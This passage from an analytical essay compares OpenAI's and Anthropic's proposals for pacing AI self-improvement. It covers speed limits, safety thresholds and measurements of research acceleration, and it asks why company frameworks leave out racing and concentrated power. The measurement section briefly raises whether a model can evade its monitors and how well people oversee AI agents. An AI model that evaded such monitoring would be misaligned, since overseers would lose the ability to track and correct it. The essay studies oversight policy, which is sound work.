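| Anthropic | Set legal speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement | Legislators |
| OpenAI | Test the most capable models, with power to recommend safeguards but not to block a release | CAISI, the US government's AI testing body |
| OpenAI | Set compatible international rules, including on when development should slow or stop | Governments, with the United States leading |
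| OpenAI | Limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, and require proof of safeguards at each new threshold | All frontier developers |

OpenAI became more willing to accept binding limits during the year. In its June policy blueprint, which Mowshowitz covers in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI called self-improvement an urgent priority for CAISI but did not propose giving the agency a veto. In September, Pachocki wanted frameworks like OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become widely mandated safety standards for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He was writing under his own name, so this may not be company policy.

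OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published two weeks after his essay, called for common measurements, protocols for reporting incidents, and a way to make national and international standards compatible. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the document appeared days before Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council. In a separate policy statement that month, OpenAI said it would work on voluntary industry standards with or without government support.

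Amodei's speed limits go further than Anthropic's framework, which requires the company to slow down at the threshold only in a few competitive situations. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Verification is a serious obstacle because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead.

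### Measuring the pace

Rules about pace require measurements, and both companies have started to publish some. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described it as three days of research output for each human day. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures.

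Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its computing power. The second is the most useful for judging whether safeguards are falling behind, because it tracks oversight directly. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures in September, but it dropped METR's check of how it allocates computing power, so outsiders must rely mainly on the company's word for that measure.

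OpenAI's November proposal uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is much easier to measure than a generation of improvement, but it does not indicate whether a model can evade its monitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by the site ai-today.org, OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, and the first safety check would test how well people can monitor a model. The proposal specified neither the threshold nor how to pass the check. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a fair criticism until OpenAI supplies the numbers.

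### Why the thresholds leave reasons out

The companies warn publicly about racing and concentrated power but mostly leave both out of their reasons for setting an AI research threshold. Neither company has explained the omission directly, so each of the several possible explanations is partly an inference.

Frameworks are built to judge individual models, while racing and power depend on the whole industry. Anthropic came close to saying this in its October roadmap, where it wrote that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

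OpenAI's data show that after it restricted Astra in August, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. The figures imply that total computing power for this training fell by only about 2 per cent. A safeguard on one model can therefore leave the pace of research almost unchanged.

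However, the AI research thresholds are the least model-specific part of the frameworks. Anthropic's acceleration test and OpenAI's one-fifth test both measure the pace of progress. A company that includes such a test in its framework could also explain there why rivals make rapid progress dangerous.

A company has to measure only the capability that triggers its safeguards, not every reason for worrying about it, so the need for measurable thresholds doesn't explain much either. OpenAI requires tracked risks to be measurable, and competitive pressure and concentrated power are hard to quantify. But OpenAI's own concern about oversight is just as hard to quantify, and Anthropic cites the global balance of power without measuring it.

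Companies may leave racing out of their frameworks because they list mainly the problems they can fix themselves, and no developer can remove competitive pressure alone. Anthropic, for example, lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the industry. This explains less well why the frameworks leave out power inside a company, since OpenAI could limit its own chief executive without anyone else's agreement. It also fits poorly with Google DeepMind's threshold, which is based on society's ability to govern AI, a problem the company cannot fix alone.

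The remaining explanation is that calling its own lead dangerous would hurt a company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the commentator Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares while telling investors of a $30 trillion market. A framework that called a large lead a hazard would give regulators a reason to ask what the company was doing about its own lead.

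Some evidence supports this explanation. The companies are specific about the risk of authoritarian states and a few unnamed companies holding too much power, and much less specific about the risk of holding too much themselves. But they may believe that their own lead is safer than a rival's. The simplest version of the explanation is wrong, because while Anthropic was preparing its share sale, Amodei admitted that being ahead accelerates the field, and Anthropic's framework includes a recommendation to limit chief executives' power. But an admission in an essay does not commit the company to anything, and Anthropic has not promised to adopt those limits.

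Anthropic's next policy will help distinguish between these explanations. The company aims to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it has not. The framework would not be limited to individual models. If Anthropic discusses the whole industry's pace in it and still does not treat its own lead as a danger, the downsides of doing so will become a more likely explanation.
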